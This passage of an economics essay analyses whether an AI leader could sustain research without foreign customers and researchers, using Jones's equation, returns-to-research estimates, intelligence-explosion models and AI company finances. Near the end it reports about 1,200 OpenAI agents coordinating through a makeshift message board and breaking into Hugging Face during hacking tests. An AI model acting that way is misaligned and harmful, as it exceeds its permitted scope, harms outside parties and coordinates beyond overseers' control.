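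Basic science seems to depend less on customers than clinical trials do. In 2006 the American government began subsidising prescription drugs for elderly and disabled people through Medicare Part D. One study of the programme found that each 1 percent increase in market size brought 2.8 percent more early clinical trials. But *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, by Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, found no effect on biomedical research over the following decade. Governments pay for much of that research. In 2004 the American National Institutes of Health spent $28.5 billion, while members of the main industry association spent about $40 billion. A leader that lost its foreign customers would probably lose trials and products before it lost basic science.

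### How AI developers pay for research now

AI developers are in the same position, because they pay to train a model before they sell any use of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) give the main figures.

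OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has filed only confidentially, so its figures come from the press. The 2025 figures appeared in the *Financial Times*, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. The latest figure comes from Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). The share of Anthropic's sales made abroad comes from a Chinese news item published almost four weeks before its accounts became public, Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026).

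| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs, January to June 2026 | $9.0 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's agreed compute spending over about ten years | More than $500 billion | Company filing |
| Share of Anthropic's 2025 revenue from outside the United States | About a third | Press report |
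| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $13 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI's spending, 2025 | $34 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate, September 2026 | About $50 billion | Press report |

Anthropic lost $0.7 billion on its operations in the first half of 2026. With a third less in sales and the same costs, it would have lost about $6 billion. It held about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, so it could have covered losses of that size for years.

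The commitments are harder to cover. They average more than $50 billion a year, and Anthropic must pay for many of them whether or not it uses the computers. Business Today reported that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July. Two thirds of that is $43 billion, less than the average yearly commitment. A tally by *The New York Times* put the contracts as high as $807 billion, though it includes some that Anthropic can cancel.

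A fast-growing home market could fill the gap quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew about 14-fold in a year, and at that pace the remaining two thirds would replace the lost third in about two months. But Anthropic said it does not expect such growth to continue, and by December 2026 there were reports that OpenAI's sales growth had stalled (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*).

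Foreigners also pay as investors. Anthropic plans to offer shares to the public in the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and parts of Europe, and the sale could raise as much as $100 billion. The American government could cut off some foreign customers. Anthropic warned investors that future export controls on advanced chips could "constrain our international expansion", according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

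### Selling, hoarding and taxing

A leader might give up foreign customers to keep its technology secret. Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano disagreed in 2019 about whether an AI project could do this and stay ahead. In Kokotajlo's model, each project can use its own secret discoveries and everything others make public. The project with the most secrets therefore knows more than any other, and its lead grows, even though the others together discover far more.

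Christiano objected that companies charge others to use their discoveries rather than giving them away, and spend the money on more research. A project that refused to sell would have a smaller budget and would still have to pay for other people's technology.

Kokotajlo thought this was true only in the long run. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent company, had never made a profit and was losing about $1 billion a year. A leading project might therefore run for five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government. He also expected the project to learn much from its rivals without paying, because one company can keep a secret more easily than the rest of the world can.

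Suppose two projects each begin by spending $10 billion a year on research. The first sells its technology and can increase its spending by 50 percent each year. The second keeps its technology secret and gets $10 billion every year from investors. After three years the seller has spent $47.5 billion and the hoarder $30 billion. If discoveries are proportional to spending and the two projects discover different things, the hoarder knows more than the seller only if it obtains at least 37 percent of the seller's discoveries. After five years it needs 62 percent. The shorter the race and the more discoveries leak, the more this calculation favours Kokotajlo's view over Christiano's.

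Wei Dai doubted that investors could fund a project that kept its technology to itself during very fast growth. He guessed that if AI sped up the economy as much as Kokotajlo and Christiano assumed, at least a tenth of all output would go into AI research, and even Google could not pay its share without earning money soon. Kokotajlo agreed, saying that anyone rich enough to fund the leading project one year would be poor compared with the next year's investors.

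Dai suggested that a company could sell AI services without selling the methods behind them, and forbid customers from using the services for AI research. Google already did something similar with its search engine, which anyone could use without learning how it worked. Kokotajlo agreed that companies would do this whenever they could. Kokotajlo later wrote that his original argument contained a big mistake, although one reviewer thought its main claim still held.

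AI companies now follow Dai's middle course. Anthropic and OpenAI charge customers to use their best models without handing over the models themselves. Both have also relied on investors' money for years, as Kokotajlo expected. OpenAI spent $21 billion more than it earned in 2025, about twenty times DeepMind's loss in 2019. But their need for customers has grown too. Constantin reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in a memo that their guiding goal was "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money that arrives sooner.

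A government can pay for research with taxes, so it doesn't need to attract investors. Kokotajlo proposed that a government could tax an economy booming from publicly known AI and spend the proceeds on a secret project, whose budget would then grow with the economy. In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly as much as the United States, a 1 percent tax raises $300 billion, about six times what Anthropic has agreed to spend on compute in an average year. If Dai was right that research would take a tenth of output, the tax would have to be far higher. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead of others technologically but doubted that a single company could.

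Christiano's argument still applies to a country in that customers the leader turns away can buy from its rivals, and their payments fund the rivals' research. A leader with a large tax base can afford to lose the income, but it can't stop other countries from spending that money on their own AI.

### Whether an automated economy can be its own customer

A country that stops trading doesn't necessarily lose demand overall. Suppose it produces 100, sells 30 of that abroad and buys 30 from abroad. When trade stops, its firms lose 30 in foreign sales, but its people can spend at home the 30 they used to spend on foreign goods. Demand shifts between industries, for example from AI companies to shoemakers. The United States has bought more from abroad than it has sold in every year since 1976, so its firms would on balance gain customers once they had learned to make what Americans used to import.

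Under full automation, people might earn little from work, so it is less obvious who would buy anything. A widely read scenario by Citrini, a research firm, predicted that AI would cause a recession by eliminating office workers' salaries. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, discussed the scenario with Phil Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026. Imas thought the conditions that would make output fall were improbable.

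Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40. After automation it could produce 200, all of which goes to the owners. If they spend 50 on themselves and 150 on new machines, firms sell everything they make. Output would fall below the original 100 only if the owners left more than half of their income neither spent nor invested. They would have to want nothing more for themselves and see no point in building anything. Patel thought it absurd that a society with human-level AI would not want more data centres.

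Orders for machines that make machines could therefore replace sales abroad. A steelmaker orders robots, the robot maker orders steel, and neither needs a foreign customer. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that a separate AI economy would be the best way to grow, even if it were possible. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu said that it would be much more efficient for AI to use existing markets and supply chains than to "set up shop on some island". Erdil added that people confuse the smallest set of factories that could keep growth going with the most efficient one.

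Investment is a good substitute for foreign customers only while people keep finding uses for machines. Trammell offered a pessimistic reading of Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing. On this reading, the value of a computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it so fast. Patel cited a finding by Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. If the same happened to robots, each additional robot would be worth less to its owner. Owners might then prefer to spend their money on services where they value having a human, such as a doctor who delivers a diagnosis.

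New products can prevent this. Trammell imagined a Mongolian economist several centuries ago predicting what people would buy in a rich, automated future. The economist might have reasoned that everyone would soon have enough yogurt, yurts and horses, and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and they still spend very little on singers. Something similar may now be happening with computing. Patel said that the Nvidia H100 chip cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips were available, because smarter models had made computing time more valuable.

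A few owners might also want more machines without limit. Someone who wants to settle other planets saves more than someone who wants a comfortable life, so over time people with unlimited wants come to own most of the wealth and decide what the economy makes. Imas doubted that many people are like this, since the rich mostly spend their money to win admiration. Trammell replied that people with unlimited wants have always existed, but that their heirs or foundations spent the fortunes.

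Demand could still fall short for a while, as it did in the 1930s. Investment depends on what people expect to sell, and expectations can change quickly. Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and other AI-related companies fell after press reports in October 2026 put OpenAI's annual revenue at about $50 billion, not the $70 billion investors had assumed. A leader that relied on its owners' orders instead of foreign sales would be more exposed to such changes. Its government could place orders in a slump, but it would have to act in time.

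Even if total demand held up, demand for particular inventions might fall. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, the market for a drug depends on the total income of the people who need it. A leader that quadrupled its output could replace three quarters of the world's customers if the new income went to patients. If it went to a few owners who spent it on robots, companies would have good reason to invent better robots. Unless the government taxed the owners and shared out the proceeds, companies would have little reason to invent drugs for people without wages, as with malaria patients today.

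Imas warned that economists don't know how much more of most things people would buy if prices fell, and said they needed a "Manhattan Project for data" to find out. Trammell's central guess is that variety will keep growing and machine-made goods will continue to absorb most spending, though he said it could go either way.

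## AI researchers in place of a larger population

A leader that could pay for its own inventions would still need researchers to make them. Under Jones's equation, a leader that was cut off from three quarters of the world's researchers could regain its lost income by adding enough AI researchers. It could add them by building more compute or by improving its software to run more of them on the same compute. AI researchers could improve the software themselves, so their number might keep growing even without new chips.

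### Jones's equation with AI labour

In Jones's equation, Δ*A* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*, the exponent *λ* reflects how well researchers work in large numbers, and *φ* reflects how past ideas affect new ones. To apply the equation to AI research, let *A* be the quality of AI algorithms, meaning how much work an AI system does with a given amount of compute. If a data centre runs 1,000 AI researchers and they find a way to do the same thinking with half the compute, it can run 2,000. Research effort *R* is then compute *C* multiplied by algorithm quality, *R* = *C* × *A*.

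Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts this into Jones's equation, which becomes

Δ*A* = *δ* × (*C* × *A*)^*λ* × *A*^*φ*.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

Δ*A*/*A* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* + *φ* − 1).

With human researchers, better algorithms affect later research only through *φ*, by making the next discovery easier or harder. With AI researchers, better algorithms also enlarge the workforce, which adds *λ* to the exponent. If *λ* + *φ* is more than 1, the growth rate rises as algorithms improve, even with fixed compute. If *λ* is 0.5 and *φ* is 0.75, for example, the exponent is 0.25, and each doubling of algorithm quality raises the growth rate by 19 percent. If *φ* is 0.25 instead, the exponent is −0.25, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 16 percent.

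As long as *φ* is below 1, the condition is the same as

*r* = *λ*/(1 − *φ*) > 1,

where *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times algorithm quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of quality also doubles the AI workforce. If *r* is above 1, the workforce therefore grows faster than discoveries get harder. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole American economy imply an *r* of about a third, so AI research will accelerate only if AI software is much easier to improve than most of what people make.

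Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, has a simpler illustration. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows although the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and any number of doublings fits into 8 months. *r* is 0.63 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

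Eth and Davidson call acceleration with fixed compute a software intelligence explosion. If *r* were 3 and the first doubling took 30 days, the next four would take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. The explosion would have to end, because there must be some limit to what software can get out of a chip, and *r* falls to zero at that limit. Progress could also be fast for a while without an explosion. If *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, each doubling would take 35 percent longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in under a year.

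### What a quarter of the compute costs

Compute enters the growth rate as *C*^*λ*, so scale still matters when AI does the research. If *λ* is 0.5, an economy with a quarter of the compute improves its algorithms half as fast from the same starting point, since the square root of one quarter is one half. It takes twice as long to reach every later level, whatever *r* is. How far it falls behind in the meantime depends on *r*. Suppose that an economy with all the compute begins by improving its algorithms at a rate that would multiply their quality by 2.7 in a year. After three years, quality will have risen by these factors:

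| Returns to research (*r*) | All the compute | A quarter of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 256 | 6.6 |

When *r* is 0.5, the smaller economy's algorithms are half as good as the larger one's. When *r* is 2, they are 1/39 as good, because the larger economy's early gains speed up its later ones.

However, an AI leader might start with better algorithms than its rivals. If *r* is 2 in this example, the growth rate rises with the fourth root of algorithm quality, so algorithms 16 times as good would double it and make up for having only a quarter of the compute. Forethought estimated that software efficiency doubles about every six months, which makes a 16-fold lead equal to about two years of progress. If *r* is 1, better algorithms don't change the growth rate, and the leader keeps improving half as fast as a rival with four times its compute. If *r* is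 below 1, better algorithms slow the leader's growth, because it has already made more of the easy discoveries. A lead in AI can make up for a lack of compute in the long run only if *r* is above 1 and rivals can't copy the leader's algorithms.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists can estimate *r* from human research by dividing the growth rate of algorithm quality by the growth rate of research effort. If the compute that a task needs halves every nine months while the number of researchers doubles every year, *r* is 12/9, or about 1.3. Forethought gathered estimates for several kinds of software, most of them from Epoch AI:

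| Kind of software | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of allocating resources | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought considered image recognition the most relevant of the five areas Epoch AI had studied, and its plausible range ran from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought's own figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. The median algorithm became 28 percent more efficient a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent.

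Eth and Davidson then adjusted these numbers by judgment. They raised them by up to a factor of two because techniques applied after a model's main training multiply the gains from better training, and by up to another factor of two because efficiency measurements miss abilities that earlier models lacked. This gave them a range of about 1 to 4. They cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, which AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would not have. The final range includes both slowing and accelerating progress.

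Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a median of 1.2. They put the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation of AI research at about 60 percent. They also simulated what would happen if *r* fell steadily as software approached its limits. In about 60 percent of the simulations, software alone produced at least as much AI progress in one year as software and compute together would produce in three years at their recent pace. In about 20 percent, it produced at least ten years' worth. The results also depend on how much AI speeds up research at the start, which they guessed would be between 2 and 32 times, and on how far software is from its limits. They called the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

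Later work has questioned whether past progress is a good guide to progress with fixed compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point to evidence that new algorithms have helped large training runs far more than small ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, and that all but a factor of about 2.6 of this gain depended on the scale of training. If the pattern holds, a country with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of improvements it could use. Losing foreign chips would also hurt its research, because many new methods would be of no use to it until it had built more compute.

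The pattern may also reflect researchers' incentives. Researchers who expected more compute every year had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale and little reason to look for others. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for different methods and find them. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and the historical data can't rule it out because compute kept growing throughout.

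### Cheaper AI workers and more capable ones

Jones's equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, who works at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found this implausible. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

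Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks that complement one another. AI can do some of them and only people can do the rest. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

If AI becomes more efficient but doesn't learn to do more research tasks, people become the bottleneck. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks. With Tadepalli's central value for how easily one task can replace another, even unlimited free AI labour would raise research output to at most about 370 times what the people could achieve alone. To exceed that limit, AI would have to learn to do more of the tasks.

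If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. A laboratory with 1,000 people and chips that can do the work of 9,000 more never has a total research effort above that of 10,000 people, even when AI can do nearly everything. Greater efficiency in effect adds researchers, as population growth does. In Tadepalli's central estimate, efficiency grows fast enough for the same chips to do 2.5 times as much work after a year. A human research workforce growing 4 percent a year would take more than 23 years to grow that much.

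Progress accelerates in this model only if efficiency and capability each have returns above 1, and the slower of the two limits the long-run rate of progress. Which one is slower also determines whether a leader working alone would be limited by its compute or by its number of researchers. If efficiency is slower, research effort ends up in proportion to compute, and the number of human researchers hardly matters. If capability is slower, effort ends up in proportion to the number of people, and a leader with only a quarter of the world's researchers would be held back by the lack of the rest, however many chips it had.

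Tadepalli estimated the returns for efficiency at 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. He divided the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff at leading laboratories, whose numbers had been rising about 2.4-fold a year. For efficiency growth, he averaged four widely differing estimates. Using only the lowest would put the returns at about 0.1, and using only the highest would put them at about 1.4.

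For capability, Tadepalli used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the longest task a model can complete half the time. That length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli used the time people needed for METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. If people had to do 40 percent of the work, one doubling would leave them with 16 percent. He removed the part of the trend that came from more compute and estimated the returns for capability at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate depends heavily on long tasks, and only 15 of the tasks in his sample had taken people more than four hours.

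Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that drew the uncertain numbers at random. Tadepalli warned against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He was more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because its returns were lower in 80 percent of the simulations. No simulation with efficiency growth in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

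If he is right about the bottleneck, a leader would depend more on chips than on foreign AI researchers. However, the model omits the compute that experiments use, and in it AI never takes over every task. It also treats AI that surpasses the best human researchers at a task as merely more efficient at it, so it could miss research speedups from superhuman judgment about which projects to pursue.

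### The time each round takes

In Jones's equation, every improvement feeds back into research immediately. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out that each round takes time, which he calls the generation time, because researchers have to design, train and deploy a better system before it can help with the next one. If the generation time has a minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into a year, so algorithm quality can't become infinite on any date, however much each round adds.

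In 1985 the American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how the time between doublings of computing speed might shrink. Suppose that the first doubling takes two years, and that AI researchers do all the work of developing faster chips and run on the new chips themselves. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. An infinite series of doublings would take only four years in total. This result depends on how quickly the doublings get shorter. If the *n*th doubling took 24/*n* months (24, 12, 8, 6 and so on), the total time would grow without limit, and computing speed would stay finite on every date.

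Ord doubts that anyone could shorten the rounds indefinitely. Some improvements, such as a better program for giving instructions to an existing model, take seconds, but they affect only a small part of the system. Training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing method would take decades. If each round improved quality by the same proportion and couldn't take less than a month, growth would speed up at first and then settle at a fast but constant rate. For example, if quality doubled every month, it would increase about 4,000-fold in a year.

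A minimum generation time would take away one advantage of a larger economy, because extra compute could make each round more productive but could no longer shorten it. A leader with fewer chips might therefore fall behind more slowly than in the table for different values of *r*. Ord also warned that we can't tell from the growth rate alone whether an explosion will follow. If capabilities grew 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on, they would outpace any exponential but never become infinite.

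### How strong the feedback is now

AI research might accelerate before AI can do all of it. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback between AI and research would have to be to sustain this acceleration in a laboratory that still employs people. They multiply three numbers: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, and how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable. Progress keeps accelerating without more people or compute if the product is above 1.

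They put the effect of research effort at about 1, since algorithm efficiency and the inputs to research had each been tripling every year. To measure capability, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Doubling algorithm efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With these values, the feedback sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

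Their estimate of the actual gain is about 9 percent a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic engineers said that using Claude made them four times as productive, which is 9 percent a point when compounded over 16 points. They would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold.

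Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the feedback further below the threshold. But they also think each point is now worth more, since GPT-5's improvement on GPT-4 helped researchers far more than GPT-2's improvement on GPT-1 did. An average over 2025 and 2026 could therefore understate the value of the latest points, and the feedback might soon become self-sustaining.

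The laboratories' own measures point to a rising contribution from AI but don't show how large it is:

| Measure | Result | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineers' own estimate of their productivity gain | About 4 times | People often misjudge how much time a tool saves them |
| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds in a day | About 8 times as many lines in 2026 as in 2024 | More lines of code need not mean more discoveries |
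| Anthropic's comparison of AI and human research decisions | AI won 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for models released in 2025 | Choosing well between options is only part of research |
| OpenAI's share of research compute that runs AI coding systems | 100 times as high in July 2026 as six months earlier | The increase says nothing about what the systems achieved |

Outside measurements are lower. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an earlier METR study found that AI slowed down experienced programmers. In the laboratories' own tests, models have generally beaten people who spent 8 to 40 hours on well-defined problems that involved making a program run faster, but they often failed at complicated debugging. Anthropic has sorted its research work into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each AI does, but it has published only the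 overall shares, so nobody outside the company can check which tasks remain.

OpenAI's figure also complicates the calculation of *r*. If AI coding systems are doing research, then research effort has grown much faster than the number of human researchers. Unless algorithms have been improving correspondingly faster, each unit of effort now yields less. Cunningham and colleagues left this out of their estimate because laboratories don't publish how much they spend on running AI researchers. Forecasters were divided on how much progress would speed up. In a METR study in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent, and people with strong forecasting records 8 percent, that growth in effective compute, meaning chips multiplied by algorithm efficiency, would triple by 2029. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor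 would exist by the end of 2028.

A leader could add a slower kind of feedback by spending its income on more chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the two kinds of feedback add together. If software feedback supplied 0.7 of the strength needed and investment in compute another 0.4, progress would accelerate, although neither would be enough alone. Investment would contribute less in autarky if the leader couldn't turn money into chips. Its contribution also depends on people's willingness to live near data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

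Even strong feedback might leave a leader short of inventions outside AI. Better algorithms help AI with work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and much of mathematics. Drug research has to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover, and a model may need data that doesn't exist yet. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI could accelerate in these areas well before the rest of the economy does. During that time the leader would still gain from foreign medical research, even if it no longer needed foreign AI research.

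### Counting human and AI researchers

A leader with a quarter of the world's research effort would need AI systems that did three times the work of its own researchers to replace the rest. Forethought guessed in 2025 that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide did some kind of AI software research, most of them outside the laboratories that build the most advanced systems. Once a company had trained a leading model, it could probably use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second. By these estimates, one company could run about as many copies as there are human AI researchers in the world.

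But AI copies can do far less research than the same number of people. The first AI systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of computing for each second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people. More copies also don't help with tasks that AI can't do, and chips that are answering customers' questions or running experiments can't run AI researchers at the same time.

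The number of copies can also understate how much thinking they do. Davidson and Houlden consider a company that replaces each of its 1,000 researchers with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast as a person. Its 30,000 copies would do as much thinking as 900,000 people. In a more advanced scenario, software improvements alone deliver six years' worth of progress at the recent pace, which could turn 30,000 expert-level copies into 30 million much better ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person.

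Counts of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, are also hard to compare with counts of researchers, because a researcher usually works all year and an agent may run for ten minutes and stop. A laboratory that started a million ten-minute agents over a year would have, on average, only about 19 running at a time. OpenAI's report of a 100-fold rise avoids this problem by measuring compute, but it gives only the change in a share, which cannot be converted into an equivalent number of researchers.

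## How many AI researchers can usefully work at once

A leader may be able to run far more AI researchers than it can find useful work for. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many a single company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In a test of AI research skills, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would fill a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI researchers as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's models, but the first ones may well cost more.

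The number of AI researchers could also grow quickly. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a laboratory whose effective compute grew tenfold a year could run 18 times as many after little more than a year, matching the increase that Bloom and colleagues found in chip research over four decades. Neither calculation accounts for whether all these AI researchers would have useful work to do.

### Why copying researchers differs from copying factories

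Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second identical factory doubles output, but a second copy of the same idea, such as a blueprint, is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore speed up invention only if they can do different useful tasks at the same time and combine the results.

Jones's equation allows for some of this through the power *λ*, but it sets no ceiling. If *λ* is 0.5, a million times as many researchers would still invent 1,000 times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible. He points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

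He therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets people or AI systems divide research, do the parts simultaneously, coordinate them and put the results together. An accurate simulation of the factory would be one example, because engineers could test many changes in it at once. Another is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. If *R* is the available research effort and *P* the most that current parallelization technology can put to use, then

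usable research effort = the smaller of *R* and *P*.

Trammell distinguishes three cases by how quickly *P* grows. Suppose that research gets harder as technology improves, so that each doubling of technology doubles the usable effort needed to keep it growing at the same rate. Suppose also that each doubling lets a laboratory run four times as many AI researchers.

| How *P* grows | Usable effort after technology doubles | Growth rate after technology doubles |
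|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | 4 times | Twice as high |
| Faster than technology, but slower than research effort | 3 times | Half as high again |
| Only as fast as technology | 2 times | Unchanged |

Progress accelerates without limit in the top two rows, though more slowly in the middle one. In the bottom row, automating research may raise the growth rate once but doesn't make it keep rising. Estimates of *r*, the returns to research, are therefore less conclusive than they seem. If *r* is below 1, research on fixed compute won't accelerate in Trammell's model either, but if it is above 1, the outcome still depends on *P*, which the standard estimates leave out.

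Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually slowed invention more than a shortage of ways to use them. But Chan and colleagues note that the American research workforce took seven decades to grow 100-fold, and that under full automation the number of AI researchers might grow that much in months or years. Universities, journals and companies had those decades to work out how to organize more people. A leading AI economy would have to reorganize its research far more quickly, and working out how is itself a research problem that may be hard to split among many researchers.

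### Steps that have to wait for other steps

Some research can't start until other research has finished. In a training run, each calculation uses the result of the one before. More chips let a laboratory do more runs at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten a single run. According to Chan and colleagues, a large run can take three months or more. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes similar problems outside research, such as predicting the motion of a physical system, where each moment depends on the last.

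A rule that the computer scientist Gene Amdahl published in 1967 gives the cost of such steps. If a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in sequence and *n* teams share the rest, the job goes

1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

times as fast. Suppose a project takes one team 100 days, and 10 of those days consist of steps that must follow one another. Ten teams finish it in 19 days and 1,000 teams in just over 10, but no number of teams can finish in less than 10. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the rule to people working with AI, and treats the new problems that only the people can solve as the part that has to happen in sequence.

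In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson offered a more hopeful calculation. By his reasoning, the 1,000 teams could keep the 100-day schedule but complete a far larger project, with 1,000 times as much of the work that they can share. This would help a leader search through thousands of candidate materials, but not develop an AI system that has to learn from its predecessor.

However many chips a laboratory has, it can't avoid doing research in sequence by building every possible model and keeping the best. Trammell shows that a model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would have 2^(10 trillion) versions even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, which is more than anyone could store. Laboratories can save time in other ways, for example by improving one model repeatedly after its main training instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues could not say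 how much time such methods would save.

### Duplicated work and identical minds

Researchers can also duplicate one another's work. Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random to test. A hundred researchers will test about 63 different ideas and 200 will test about 87, so doubling the number of researchers increases the number of ideas tested by only a little more than a third. According to *Academia x Industry* (2026), which discusses chip design, research teams that use AI agents risk rediscovering the same innovations in parallel. It advises researchers to work out what will appear anyway and spend their time on harder, longer-term problems.

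A coordinator could avoid the duplication by giving each researcher a different idea, but only if the researchers think of different ideas. If every copy of a model thinks of the same 20 ideas out of the 100, a hundred copies will soon test all 20, and a million copies can do no more. Trammell suspects that today's systems have this weakness. He offers a thought experiment in which a hundred copies of a model as clever as Einstein might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with one Niels Bohr. He expects the weakness to shrink, because companies can alter artificial neural networks much more easily than anyone can alter a brain, and so could train AI teams to be more varied than human ones. Some limits may be common to all models, though. *From AGI to ASI* mentions the hypothesis that AI systems trained mainly on human writing could remain within existing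 human concepts.

Teams that develop improvements independently may also gain much less from combining them than their separate results suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much compute various innovations save in training language models. If the savings had multiplied, the innovations together would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 21.7, but the actual factor was 7.9.

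AI copies also have great advantages as colleagues. Trammell notes that a new copy can join a project already knowing its history, and that copies can share code and experimental records directly. They presumably won't leave to found rival companies, and some growth models suggest that this would speed up invention greatly. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay on groups of cooperating AI systems, adds that people speak much more slowly than they think, whereas AI systems could exchange data at any rate their designers chose. A group of them could also redesign how it works together.

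One recent case shows that large groups of copies can organize themselves. Chan and colleagues recount that OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately, but agents communicated through a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sharing what works in a break-in is easier than agreeing which research idea deserves a year of work, so the case is weak evidence of how 1,200 AI scientists would perform.

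*AGIs as collectives* also describes two ways in which groups fall short. A human with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. Groups are also hard to train, because a member trying a new skill can disrupt the others. The group then earns a lower reward, and that member learns to stop trying it.

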